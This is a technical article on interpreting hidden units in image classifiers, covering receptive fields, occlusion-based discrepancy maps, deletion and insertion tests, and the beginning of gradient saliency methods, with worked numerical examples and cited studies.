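# Locating the image regions behind a hidden unit's activation: discrepancy maps, saliency maps and class activation maps

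## Units, activations and receptive fields

A neural network that classifies images passes the pixels through a series of hidden layers before it outputs a label. Each hidden layer contains many units, simple elements that each output a number. Some units respond strongly to images that share something recognisable, such as dog faces, car wheels or printed text, although nobody programmed them to. Researchers studying such a unit usually want to know which part of an image caused the response, and they show it with a heatmap over the image.

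There are several ways to make the heatmap. A discrepancy map shows how much the unit's response changes when the researcher covers each part of the image. A saliency map scores each pixel by passing gradients, or a related quantity called relevance, backwards through the network. An activation map is the unit's own grid of responses, enlarged to the size of the image. A class activation map adds up the grids of many units, weighted by their importance for one class, such as "dog". These maps can look similar but measure different things, and interpreting any of them requires some knowledge of how a unit gets its value and how much of the image can affect it.

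### From filter to activation

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small arrays of weights, to an image. The layer places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds up the products. It then moves the filter by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image.

Suppose an image is five pixels wide and five high, with zeros in the two left columns and ones in the other three. A three-by-three filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. At the leftmost position, each row of the patch is 0, 0, 1 and contributes 1, so the sum is 3. One pixel to the right, each row is 0, 1, 1 and the sum is still 3. At the last position, all the pixels are ones, so the weights cancel and the sum is 0. The filter takes these three positions at each of three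 heights, which gives a 3×3 grid with 3, 3, 0 in every row. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. If the image were mirrored, with the bright columns on the left, each row of sums would be 0, −3, −3, and ReLU would turn the whole grid to zeros. The filter therefore responds only to edges that go from dark to bright, left to right.

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers called activations. A layer has many filters, and each filter in the next layer takes input from all of their grids. Pooling layers between some of the convolutions shrink each grid, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

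### What counts as a unit

"Unit" usually means a channel, which is one filter with its whole grid of outputs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) count this way in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* when they list 256 units for the fifth convolutional layer of their networks. That layer's grid has 13×13 positions, so counting single neurons, each of them one channel at one position, gives 43,264. The neurons in a channel share their weights and differ only in the patch of image they cover, so we can describe what the channel as a whole detects, but we have to determine which pixels mattered separately for each neuron. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) scores the pixels for every neuron in a channel, then averages the scores to describe the channel.

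A unit can also be a direction in a layer's activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a network's meaningful features correspond to directions, which only sometimes line up with single neurons. Researchers now usually find such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a layer's activations so that only a few directions are active at once. Each direction it finds is called an SAE feature.

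Vision transformers, the other main family of image networks, arrange their activations differently. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector called a token. A 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches yields 14×14, or 196, patch tokens. The network adds a class token, which starts with no image content and comes to represent the image as a whole. Each token also receives a position embedding, a learned vector that marks its place in the sequence. In every layer, self-attention then moves information between tokens, and a small network processes each token separately. A unit here may be one neuron of that small network, one coordinate of the token vector, or an SAE feature. Its activations over the patch tokens form a 14×14 grid that looks like a convolutional one, but a cell's position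 shows only which patch its token started from.

### Top-activating images

To see what a unit responds to, researchers run a large set of images through the network, record the unit's activation on each and keep the images with the highest activations. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) show the nine strongest activations of each channel they examine, using the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Zhou and colleagues searched about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, and gave human annotators the top 60 for each unit.

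A channel has many activations per image, so the ranking of images depends on how one reduces the grid to a single number. If a channel has a 6×6 grid, one image might produce an activation of 30 at a single position and zero elsewhere, while another produces 5 at all 36 positions. The first image ranks higher by maximum (30 against 5), but the second ranks higher by mean (5 against 0.83). Ranking by the mean therefore favours patterns that fill the picture, such as grass or brickwork, over compact ones like a face.

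Top-activating images are also a tiny fraction of the data. Sixty images out of 200,000 are 0.03 per cent, and because they all produce extreme activations, they provide little evidence about what causes the moderate activations that make up most of a unit's activity. The top images also depend on the image set, and will include no dog faces if the set has no dogs.

### Where it fires, what drives it, what it detects

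Suppose a channel's top images all show dogs' faces, and a new photograph shows a dog on a lawn with a ball. A heatmap for this channel might answer any of three questions.

One question is which positions in the unit's grid have high activations. The network already computes these values, so they only need to be read off. Another is which pixels in the image cause the activation. The strongest position might sit over a dog's forehead while the activation depends on the eyes and snout, or partly on a ball. Finding out requires altering the image or tracing the activation back to the pixels by calculation. Zeiler and Fergus altered the image. They slid a grey square over a photograph of a Pomeranian and recorded the total activity of the strongest channel in the fifth layer, which fell when the square covered the dog's face.

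A single photograph cannot show what a unit detects, because that depends on the unit's behaviour across images. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah illustrates this with neuron 409 in layer 4b of Google's InceptionV1 network. The images that excite it show dog heads, but it might detect dog heads, snouts with a large receptive field around them, or a fur texture that occurs only on heads. In a heatmap of any one photograph, a bright patch over the face would be consistent with all three. Olah instead used feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image step by step to raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image combined snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours the dog-head reading.

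Top-activating images can also seem unrelated when they share a feature that drives the unit. Zeiler and Fergus found nine patches for one fifth-layer channel that seemed to have little in common. When they traced the activations back to the pixels, they saw that the channel responded to the grass in the background. Other neurons respond to several unrelated features, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no shared visual element that would explain all three. Even an accurate map of the pixels that drive this neuron in a cat photograph would not show that it also responds to cars.

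Published terminology tends not to distinguish these questions. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses "neuron" and "filter" interchangeably, and calls a channel's activation map a "receptive field" once it has been enlarged and thresholded. The resulting map shows where the channel is active, but whether it also shows the pixels responsible depends on the receptive field in the stricter sense.

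### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field of a unit at one position is the set of all input pixels that could affect it. It follows from the architecture alone, whatever the weights. A filter in the first layer covers a patch as wide as its kernel. Each later layer widens the field by its kernel size minus one, counted in steps of the grid below, and one such step spans as many pixels as the product of all the earlier strides. With kernel sizes k and strides s, the width r after layer n is

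rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + (kₙ − 1) × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁, starting from r₀ = 1.

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the equivalent closed form, which sums the added terms over all layers and adds one. AlexNet, the 2012 network whose design Zhou and colleagues used, is a convenient example.

| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Field width | Grid |
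|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 55×55 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 | 27×27 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 | 27×27 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 | 13×13 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 | 13×13 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 | 13×13 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 | 13×13 |
| pool5 | 3 | 2 | 16 | 32 | 195 | 6×6 |

The third convolution has a kernel only 3 wide, but it adds 32 pixels to the width of the receptive field because neighbouring positions in its input are 16 pixels apart in the image. By pool5 the field is 195 pixels wide. Conv1 needs an input 227 pixels wide to produce 55 positions across, so one pool5 neuron can depend on 86 per cent of the image's width.

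When a unit is near the image border, part of its receptive field falls outside the image. Convolutional layers usually pad their input with zeros around the edges so that the grid does not shrink, and in AlexNet this padding amounts to 64 pixels on each side by pool5. With pixels numbered from 0 to 226, the field of the leftmost pool5 position runs from −64 to 130, and each subsequent field starts 32 pixels further right. Only the two middle positions of the six have fields wholly within the image.

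In later convolutional networks, receptive fields grew larger than the input images. Araujo, Norris and Sim calculate receptive fields of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. These networks date from 2014 to 2016 and take images roughly 224 to 299 pixels across. When a network has several paths from input to output, as ResNets do, its receptive field is the largest among those paths, provided the paths are aligned. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2023) examines classifiers that justify their decisions by matching parts of the image to parts of training images. In most of the underlying networks, every position in the layer used for matching depended on every pixel of the image, although the published heatmaps highlighted small regions.

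A pixel outside a unit's theoretical receptive field cannot affect the unit, so a map that highlights one is wrong. The field cannot be used to tell which pixels inside it matter, and in a deep network it can cover the whole image.

### The effective receptive field

Pixels within the receptive field do not all affect the unit equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, define the effective receptive field as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on the unit. They measure impact by the partial derivative of the unit's output with respect to each pixel, which is how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. To compute this derivative, they set the gradient to 1 at the centre of the output grid and 0 everywhere else, then run backpropagation, the standard training procedure, back to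 the image.

Influence is concentrated near the centre of the receptive field because central pixels have more paths to the unit. Three convolutions with 3×3 kernels and stride 1 give a field seven pixels wide. Along one dimension, the pixels have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the unit. An edge pixel has only one because its path must move inwards at every layer. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths, each corner has 1, and the whole field has 729. If all the weights are equal, the inner 3×3 block has about half the influence, although it holds only 9 of the 49 pixels.

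With more layers this profile approaches a Gaussian. A path from the unit to a pixel is a series of small sideways steps, one per layer, and by the central limit theorem the sum of many independent steps is roughly Gaussian. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the same process starting from a single pixel, whose intensity diffuses over its neighbours layer after layer. For n layers of equal weights and kernel size k, Luo and colleagues get a standard deviation of √(n(k² − 1)/12). With 3×3 kernels, twenty layers have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 3.7 pixels, while eighty layers have a field 161 pixels wide and a standard deviation of 7.3. The theoretical width nearly quadruples but the standard deviation only doubles, so the share of the theoretical field that has much influence on the unit shrinks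 with depth.

The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that all layers have the same weights or, for random weights, the same variance up to a constant. To include ReLU, it also treats the gradients as independent of the weights. A trained network satisfies neither condition exactly. In simulations with artificial networks, effective size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

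Training can enlarge the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label the parts of street scenes. Its top units had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels, but their effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after it, still under a third of the theoretical width. Zhou and colleagues also found effective fields smaller than the theoretical ones, by covering parts of images instead of computing gradients. In their scene network, units at pool5 had a theoretical field 195 pixels wide and an effective field that averaged 72.

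Most published effective receptive fields are averaged over images and over other dimensions, such as channels. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) takes the mean of all channels at one grid position, computes its gradient with respect to the pixels, keeps the positive part and accumulates the result over many images. This produces a smooth bump that describes the layer's typical behavior. It cannot show which pixels drove one dog-face channel on one photograph, where the dog may be off to the side. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) uses the term "instance-specific effective receptive field" for a score assigned to every pixel for one feature and one image. Maps of the pixels that drive a unit are all estimates of this field.

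### The receptive field of a token

Before the first attention layer, a patch token depends only on its own patch. The self-attention layer computes a similarity score between each token and every token in the sequence, including itself, and the softmax function converts these scores into weights that sum to one. The token's update is the weighted sum of vectors computed from all the tokens. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every patch contributes to the update. For example, if one of 197 tokens scores 4 with itself and 0 with each of the others, its weight on itself is about 22 per cent and its weight on each of the others is about 0.4 per cent, which adds up to 78 per cent for the other 196. The theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first attention layer onwards, except in transformers that restrict attention to local windows.

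Actual influence is again uneven, but for a different reason. A transformer layer's residual connections add its update to the old token instead of replacing it, so each token carries its original patch forward. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured gradients at the central position, averaged over all channels and 32 images. In ResNets, the effective receptive field was local and grew gradually. In vision transformers, it became much more global midway through the network but kept a strong peak on the token's own patch. Most of that peak disappeared when they measured the attention output before the residual addition. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) reports the same pattern, with a bright central patch and some influence from the others,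 and finds a wider spread in larger models.

A bright centre in such an average is weak evidence about any particular unit. Residual connections carry the patch's own content forward in all channels taken together, but a single channel or SAE feature may respond mainly to information that attention brought in from other patches. Only attribution for that unit on that image can show whether it does.

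## Discrepancy maps: covering parts of the image and measuring the unit

The most direct way to find the pixels that drive a unit is to change some of them and measure how the unit's activation changes. A discrepancy map does this by covering one part of the image at a time with a small patch, called an occluder. The method only requires running the network and reading the unit's activation, so it can be used without gradients or knowledge of the weights.

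### The procedure

Zhou and colleagues used discrepancy maps to measure receptive fields in two AlexNet networks, one trained on ImageNet's objects and the other, Places-CNN, on photographs of scenes. For each unit, they took the K images that activated it most from their set of 200,000. They made many copies of each image and covered a different location in each copy with an 11×11-pixel patch of random values, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time. They then ran the copies through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation differed from its value on the original image.

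The paper reports about 5,000 copies per image. A 227 × 227 pixel image has (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 occluder positions across and 73 down, or 5,329 in total.

Let a(x) be the unit's activation on image x, and xᵢ the copy in which occluder i covers the square Sᵢ. The fall in activation is Δᵢ = a(x) − a(xᵢ), which is negative if the activation rises. A simple map gives each pixel p the average size of the change over the n(p) occluders that cover it:

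D(p) = (1/n(p)) × Σ |Δᵢ|, summed over all i for which Sᵢ contains p.

Without the division, the edges of every image would look unimportant, because a corner pixel lies under only one occluder while an interior pixel lies under 9 to 16.

D shows the important region in one photograph. To get the unit's typical field, Zhou and colleagues averaged the maps of its K images, but first they had to line them up, since the dog may stand on the left in one picture and on the right in the next. They shifted each map so that the location of the strongest activation came to the centre:

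F(q) = (1/K) × Σ Dₖ(cₖ + q), summed over the K images,

where cₖ is that location in image k and q is the offset from it. Neighbouring fields in AlexNet's pool5 layer are 32 pixels apart, so if the second column responds most in one image and the fifth in another, their maps need a relative shift of 96 pixels before averaging.

Discrepancy maps take a lot of computing. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, used K = 25 to map the units of a network they compared with human brain recordings. With 5,329 copies per image, 25 images require 133,225 runs of the network for one unit, and about 34 million for a layer of 256 units that each have their own top images. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector*, needed fewer runs because they used the same images for every unit, and a single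 run gives the activations of all the units. They found that field sizes measured with 100 images differed by at most 0.1 pixels from those measured with 300.

### Measured field sizes

Zhou and colleagues treated the fields as squares and compared their widths, in pixels, with the theoretical ones.

| Layer | Theoretical width | Places-CNN, measured | ImageNet network, measured | Places-CNN, share of theoretical width |
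|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 53% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 37% |

From pool1 to pool5, the theoretical width of the receptive field grows tenfold, while the measured width grows fourfold. A pool5 field 72 pixels wide has only 14 per cent of the theoretical area. Field sizes barely differ between the two networks, although one was trained on objects and the other on scenes, so they seem to depend more on the architecture than on the training images. The spread of 20 pixels at pool5 is large enough that a single figure for the layer will be far from the measured width of many units.

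Measuring a width also requires a rule for where the field ends, because the averaged map fades out gradually. Xiang and colleagues counted the pixels that scored at least the map's mean and took the square root of the count. For VGG-16 they got 25.4 pixels out of a theoretical 40 at the end of the third block of convolutions, 54.1 out of 92 at the end of the fourth and 104.2 out of 196 at the end of the fifth. The share falls with depth here too, from 64 to 53 per cent, but stays well above the 37 per cent in AlexNet. That difference may not come from the networks, because Xiang and colleagues added up the changes at all positions of a channel's grid, so their maps include pixels that affect only the neighbours of the strongest neuron. Both teams found that fields fill less of their theoretical width in deeper layers, and that trend is more reliable than any individual width.

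### From monkey neurons to grey squares

Neuroscientists faced the same problem before there were deep networks to study. Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues recorded from single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the brain's object recognition pathway. They found an object that made a neuron fire, then simplified its image step by step for as long as the neuron kept firing. They took what remained to be the feature that the neuron needed. Zhou and colleagues cite this work as a forerunner of their own image simplification, and Cichy and colleagues describe their mapping of network units as "a neuroscience-inspired reduction method".

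Before discrepancy maps existed, Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011) tried the reduction procedure on an artificial network in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal cortex*. They trained a small convolutional network on 12 images from Tanaka's studies and selected neurons that each responded far more to one image than to the others. When they presented a reduced version of that image, the neuron's response dropped sharply, while the other neurons' responses hardly changed. With only 12 training images, the study shows little more than that the procedure can be run on a network.

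Knoblich and Riesenhuber (2002) had already shown, in *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation*, that such a search can miss what a unit prefers. They ran the simplification on a computer model of the visual cortex in which they had set each unit's preference themselves. One unit, tuned to a particular face, responded weakly to a picture of a fire extinguisher. Its response grew as the picture was simplified and peaked when only the handle was left. An experimenter who knew nothing else would have concluded that the unit detects sharp protrusions, even though it responded about twice as strongly to the face as to the handle.

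Discrepancy maps share this limitation, because covering parts of an extinguisher image cannot show that the unit responds more strongly to faces. Starting from the unit's top images makes this error less likely, provided the image set includes whatever activates the unit most.

Zeiler and Fergus replaced the hand-guided simplification with a grey square scanned across the image. They recorded both the activity of the strongest channel and the probability of the correct class, which sometimes depended on different parts of the image. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded most to text on the bodywork, while the classifier depended most on the wheel. In a picture with several objects, the channel responded to people's faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. A map of the class score therefore cannot substitute for a map of the unit, even when the unit is the most active one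 in its layer.

Later researchers mostly used discrepancy maps when a unit's own activation map was too coarse. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a tool for tracing how small disturbances mislead a network. The tool uses discrepancy maps for ResNet-101 because neurons in that network's top layers have such large receptive fields. On pictures of a panda, the maps highlighted the head. *When was that made?* (2016) applies the method to networks that estimate the decade in which a car or piece of clothing was made. The researchers assigned each correctly dated photograph to the units that contributed most to the prediction, so each map is for a unit that the network used for that decision.

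### Two patches, three units

A discrepancy map records how a unit's activation changes when one patch of the image is covered and the rest is left alone. How that change relates to the evidence the unit uses depends on how the unit combines its inputs. Suppose an image has two patches of evidence, the left with strength L = 1 and the right with strength R = 0.9, and covering a patch sets its strength to 0. Consider three units that respond to these patches. The first takes the larger of the two strengths, the second needs both patches, and the third is excited by the left patch and inhibited by the right.

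| Unit | Activation | Fall when L is covered | Fall when R is covered | Fall when both are covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(L, R) | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, L + R − 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| max(0, L − 0.5R) | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.55 |

The map for the maximum unit is nearly blank, with 0.1 on the left and 0 on the right, even though covering both patches at once removes the whole activation. When only one patch is covered, the other keeps the activation almost unchanged, so the map misses the importance of both. This is common, because every max-pooling layer takes the largest of several inputs.

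The conjunction unit has the opposite problem. Covering either patch reduces its activation to zero, so the map gives each patch the full 0.9. The scores add up to 1.8, twice the unit's activation, so they cannot be shares of it. They do correctly show that both patches are necessary.

In the inhibited unit, covering the left patch lowers the activation by 0.55, and covering the right patch raises it by 0.45. A map of absolute changes shows both patches as bright and similar in strength, so a viewer would wrongly conclude that both increase the activation.

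### Choices that change the map

*Occluder size.* A small occluder may leave enough of a pattern visible to keep the unit active. If a unit responds to fur, covering 11×11 pixels of a large dog's fur will hardly change its activation, for the same reason that covering one patch doesn't affect the maximum unit. A large occluder can cover both patches at once, but it gives a less precise location. An occluder of width d touches an eye of width w from w + d − 1 positions along a line, so an 11-pixel occluder touches an 8-pixel eye from 18 positions, and a 32-pixel occluder touches it from 39. Fu (2023), in *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a University of Washington thesis, scaled the occluder to a tenth of the theoretical receptive field's width, which is 16 pixels for AlexNet's conv5 layer.

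The fill used to cover a square is itself an image patch, and the unit may respond to it. For example, the edge filter from the previous section, with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right, outputs 0 everywhere on a blank image in which every pixel is 1. If we cover a square of that image with black (zeros), the pixels go from dark to bright at the square's right-hand border, and the filter outputs 3 there. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, it outputs 1.5. The map would show a strong effect where the original image had nothing for the filter to detect.

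Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, see an advantage in using random pixels rather than Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, because the network may pick up the clean edges of a single-colour patch. In experiments with their own software, they found that the colour of the box affected which features looked important. But Fu points out that a unit that responds to fine, busy texture may also respond to noise. Replacing the texture with random pixels would then change the unit's activation little, and the map would understate the texture's importance.

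An occluder with soft edges avoids the border. In *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) slid a Gaussian mask over greyscale images. The mask replaces the pixels at its centre with the local mean brightness and fades gradually into the original image around them. They were studying a model trained to match the activity of mouse visual cortex, and they measured the change in a whole feature map, whereas Zhou and colleagues measured a single unit. They rescaled each occlusion map to run from 0 to 1, counted the connected regions above 0.6, and found about six per image, with an average size of 148 pixels.

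The size of those regions depends heavily on the mask, which has a standard deviation of 4 pixels. Wang and colleagues used it both to cover parts of the image and to spread each measured change over the map. If the change is proportional to how much of a pixel the mask hides, a single sensitive pixel would produce a region of about 100 pixels. The rescaling also gives every image's map a maximum of 1, even when covering parts of the image made almost no difference to the unit's activation.

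Keeping the sign of the change separates excitation from inhibition. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, colour a location red where covering it lowers the class score and blue where covering it raises the score. Taking absolute values can discard considerable information. In the monkey experiments that Knoblich and Riesenhuber modelled, for example, simplifying a picture activated additional patches of cortex in 58 per cent of cases. Zeiler and Fergus covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and compared which fifth-layer features went up and which went down. The pattern was more consistent for eyes and noses, with an average disagreement of 0.067 to 0.079, than for randomly chosen parts, where it was 0.107.

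Fu nevertheless used absolute values because the sign alone does not distinguish between two possible causes of a fall in activation. The occluder may have hidden something the unit responds to, or it may have put noise where the unit prefers a blank area.

The researcher must also decide which positions to read a channel's activations from. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs, and a dog-face channel has an activation of 30 at one dog, 28 at the other and 0 elsewhere.

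| Value read | Fall when the first dog is covered | Fall when the second dog is covered |
|---|---|---|
| The position of the first dog | 30 | 0 |
| The maximum over the grid | 2 | 0 |
| The sum over the grid | 30 | 28 |

Taking the channel's maximum gives the maximum unit from the earlier example, and both dogs almost disappear from the map. Measuring at a fixed position shows what drove one particular neuron, while summing over positions shows what drives the channel anywhere in the image. Zeiler and Fergus summed the activations and tracked the total, whereas Xiang and colleagues added up the absolute changes at all positions. If covering part of the image moves an activation of 10 to the neighbouring position, the total stays the same, but the sum of absolute changes is 20.

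### The objection that covered images are unnatural

A photograph with a square of noise in it is unlike the photographs the network was trained on. When the network's activations change on such an image, part of the change may come from the missing content and part from the unfamiliar noise. The map has only one number per location, so it doesn't separate the two effects. This problem is more general than stray edges, because deep layers respond to combinations of features, and training does not determine how they should respond to combinations that never occurred.

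Researchers have proposed several remedies, and each changes what the map measures. One is to blur the patch, which introduces no foreign colours or hard border but removes only fine detail. A unit that responds to broad areas of green will stay active when the occluder blurs part of a lawn, so the map will miss the lawn.

Inpainting uses a second model to fill the covered region with plausible content. If the occluder covers one of a dog's eyes, a good inpainting model will draw another eye there. The unit's activation then hardly changes, so the eye gets a low score even if the unit depends on it. The score therefore measures how much the unit relies on details that cannot be predicted from the surroundings.

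Prediction difference analysis makes that measure explicit. It draws many possible patches from a probability distribution conditioned on the surrounding pixels, runs the network on each, and subtracts the average result from the original output:

Δᵢ = a(x) − E[a(x with a sampled patch in Sᵢ)].

Averaging over several fillings prevents one odd filling from deciding the score. But ten samples per location would raise the number of runs per image from 5,329 to 53,290, and the result still depends on the quality of the distribution being sampled. A simple statistical model of neighbouring pixels produces patches that look like coloured noise, which was the original problem. A powerful generative model fills in a covered eye with another eye, so the unit's activation may barely change.

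The remaining option is to train the network on images with random parts masked out, so that masks become familiar and it can learn to treat them as missing information. This works well for someone building a network they want to explain later, but it is little help in studying a unit in an existing network, because further training changes the weights and may change the unit.

There is no neutral way to remove a patch, because its measured importance depends on whether it is replaced with grey, noise, blur or plausible content. An easy precaution is to compute the map with two or more fills and put more trust in the regions that stay bright in all of them. This dependence casts more doubt on small differences between regions than on a large effect, such as an activation that collapses whenever anything covers a dog's snout.

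### Deletion and insertion tests

Covering one patch at a time misses redundant evidence. The obvious extension is to keep earlier patches covered while adding new ones, and researchers use this cumulative form mainly to grade other heatmaps. In a deletion test, one ranks the pixels by their score on a map, covers them from the highest down, and records the activation after every step. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the activation falls quickly, and the area under the curve is small. An insertion test starts from an image that is entirely covered or blurred and reveals the highest-ranked pixels first, so a good map yields a large area. With n equal steps and activations a₀, a₁, …, aₙ, the area is

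A = (1/n) × Σ (aⱼ₋₁ + aⱼ)/2, summed from j = 1 to n.

For the maximum unit above, a map that ranks the left patch first gives a deletion curve of 1, 0.9, 0. The drop to 0 at the second step shows evidence that the discrepancy map missed. The area under the curve is 0.70, and ranking the right patch first would give 0.75, so the area barely distinguishes the two rankings. The order matters much more for the inhibited unit, where the area is 0.14 with the left patch first and 0.64 with the right patch first. With the left patch first, this unit's insertion curve is 0, 1, 0.55. The activation rises above its full-image value and then drops when the inhibiting patch appears, which the area alone would not show.

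The conjunction unit scores 0.225 on both tests in either order. This is a good deletion score but a poor insertion score for the same ranking. The areas depend on how the unit combines its evidence as well as on the quality of the map, so comparing them between units makes little sense.

Zhou and colleagues had used a more careful cumulative procedure on the class score of Places-CNN. They repeatedly removed the image segment whose loss lowered the score least, until the network no longer classified the scene correctly. With object outlines drawn by people as the segments, the bed remained in 87 per cent of the reduced bedroom images, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. Paintings remained in 81 per cent of the reduced art gallery images. The procedure handles redundancy because it measures the score again after every removal. For the maximum unit, removing the right patch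 would not lower the activation, but then removing the left one would, so the procedure would keep the left patch. A deletion test cannot make this correction because it follows a ranking fixed in advance.

Cumulative covering makes the problem of unnatural images worse. Halfway along a deletion curve, half of the picture is gray or noise, and at the start of an insertion curve the input is a few fragments on an empty background. A map may then score well because covering its top pixels creates a pattern that disrupts the network, whether or not those pixels mattered in the original photograph. It is also somewhat circular to use removal to judge maps that were made by removal with the same fill.

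### A comparison with gradients and with bars

One way to check whether occluders distort a map is to compare it with a map made without changing the image. Fu did this for AlexNet with guided backpropagation, which passes gradients back from the unit to the pixels and drops the negative ones. For each unit, Fu took the 100 image patches with the highest activations and the 100 with the lowest, made maps with both methods and averaged them. The occlusion maps looked like the sum of two gradient maps, one for the regions that excite the unit and one for those that suppress it, and correlated almost perfectly with that sum.

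This correlation supports using occlusion to measure a unit's average field, but less strongly than it seems to. According to the thesis, near-zero pixels inflate this kind of correlation. If most of both maps is black, they will correlate even when their bright parts differ. In conv3 to conv5, most of the averaged gradient maps were also smooth bumps in the middle of the field, and two centred bumps will agree whatever the unit responds to. The comparison does not show that the two methods would highlight the same part of a single photograph.

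Fu mainly studied an older technique from neurophysiology, which maps a neuron's receptive field by showing it bars of light. Unlike occlusion, which covers part of a photograph, this technique adds a simple shape to a blank screen. Fu presented 33,984 black and white bars of various lengths, widths, orientations and positions to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In AlexNet's second convolutional layer, the bar maps located the centre of a unit's exciting region roughly correctly, and its horizontal positions on the bar and gradient maps had a correlation of 0.81. This agreement weakened in the deeper layers of AlexNet and VGG-16, and was irregular in ResNet-18.

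The bars failed because deep units responded only weakly to them. In AlexNet, even the best black or white bar typically produced less than half the average activation of a unit's ten best natural patches, and some units gave no positive response to any bar. Adding colours helped with a few units, including a conv3 unit that responds to magenta spots, but no AlexNet unit responded to any bar as strongly as to its best natural patch. This is a good reason to study deep units by starting from a natural image that already excites the unit and removing parts of it, even though the removal makes the image less natural.

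## Saliency maps for a hidden unit: gradients and relevance passed backwards

A discrepancy map takes thousands of network runs per image, while the simplest saliency map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, because backpropagation computes the influence of every pixel at once. Researchers developed most saliency methods to explain class scores, such as a network's score for "dog", but the calculation works for any single number inside the network, including a hidden unit's activation.

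### Starting from a hidden unit

To aim a saliency method at a hidden unit, one cuts the network off after the unit's layer and treats the unit's activation as the output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, write the resulting map as

S = ∂⟨p, φ(x)⟩/∂x,

where φ(x) holds all the layer's activations for image x, and p is an array of the same shape with a 1 at the chosen neuron and 0 everywhere else. The angle brackets multiply matching entries and add up the products, which leaves only the chosen neuron's activation, a(x). The layers above it have no effect on the map. Kim and colleagues treat any hidden feature in the same way, by attributing the feature's own output to the pixels.

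For a channel, the choice of p matters as much as the choice of reading did for discrepancy maps. Setting p to 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere gives a map for that neuron, while setting it to 1 at every position gives the gradient of the channel's summed activation. If a ReLU has set the activation to zero, the gradient is also zero, so the map is blank and doesn't show what kept the unit inactive.

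### Three rules at a ReLU

The plain gradient gives each pixel i the score ∂a/∂xᵢ, the same derivative that Luo and colleagues used to measure effective receptive fields. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the gradient to map class scores. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation also send a signal back through the network's weights but treat ReLUs differently. Let y be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, and g the signal that reaches the ReLU from above on the backward pass.

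| Method | Passes g on if | y = 2, g = 5 | y = 2, g = −3 | y = −1, g = 4 | y = −1, g = −6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | y > 0 | 5 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolutional network | g > 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and g > 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

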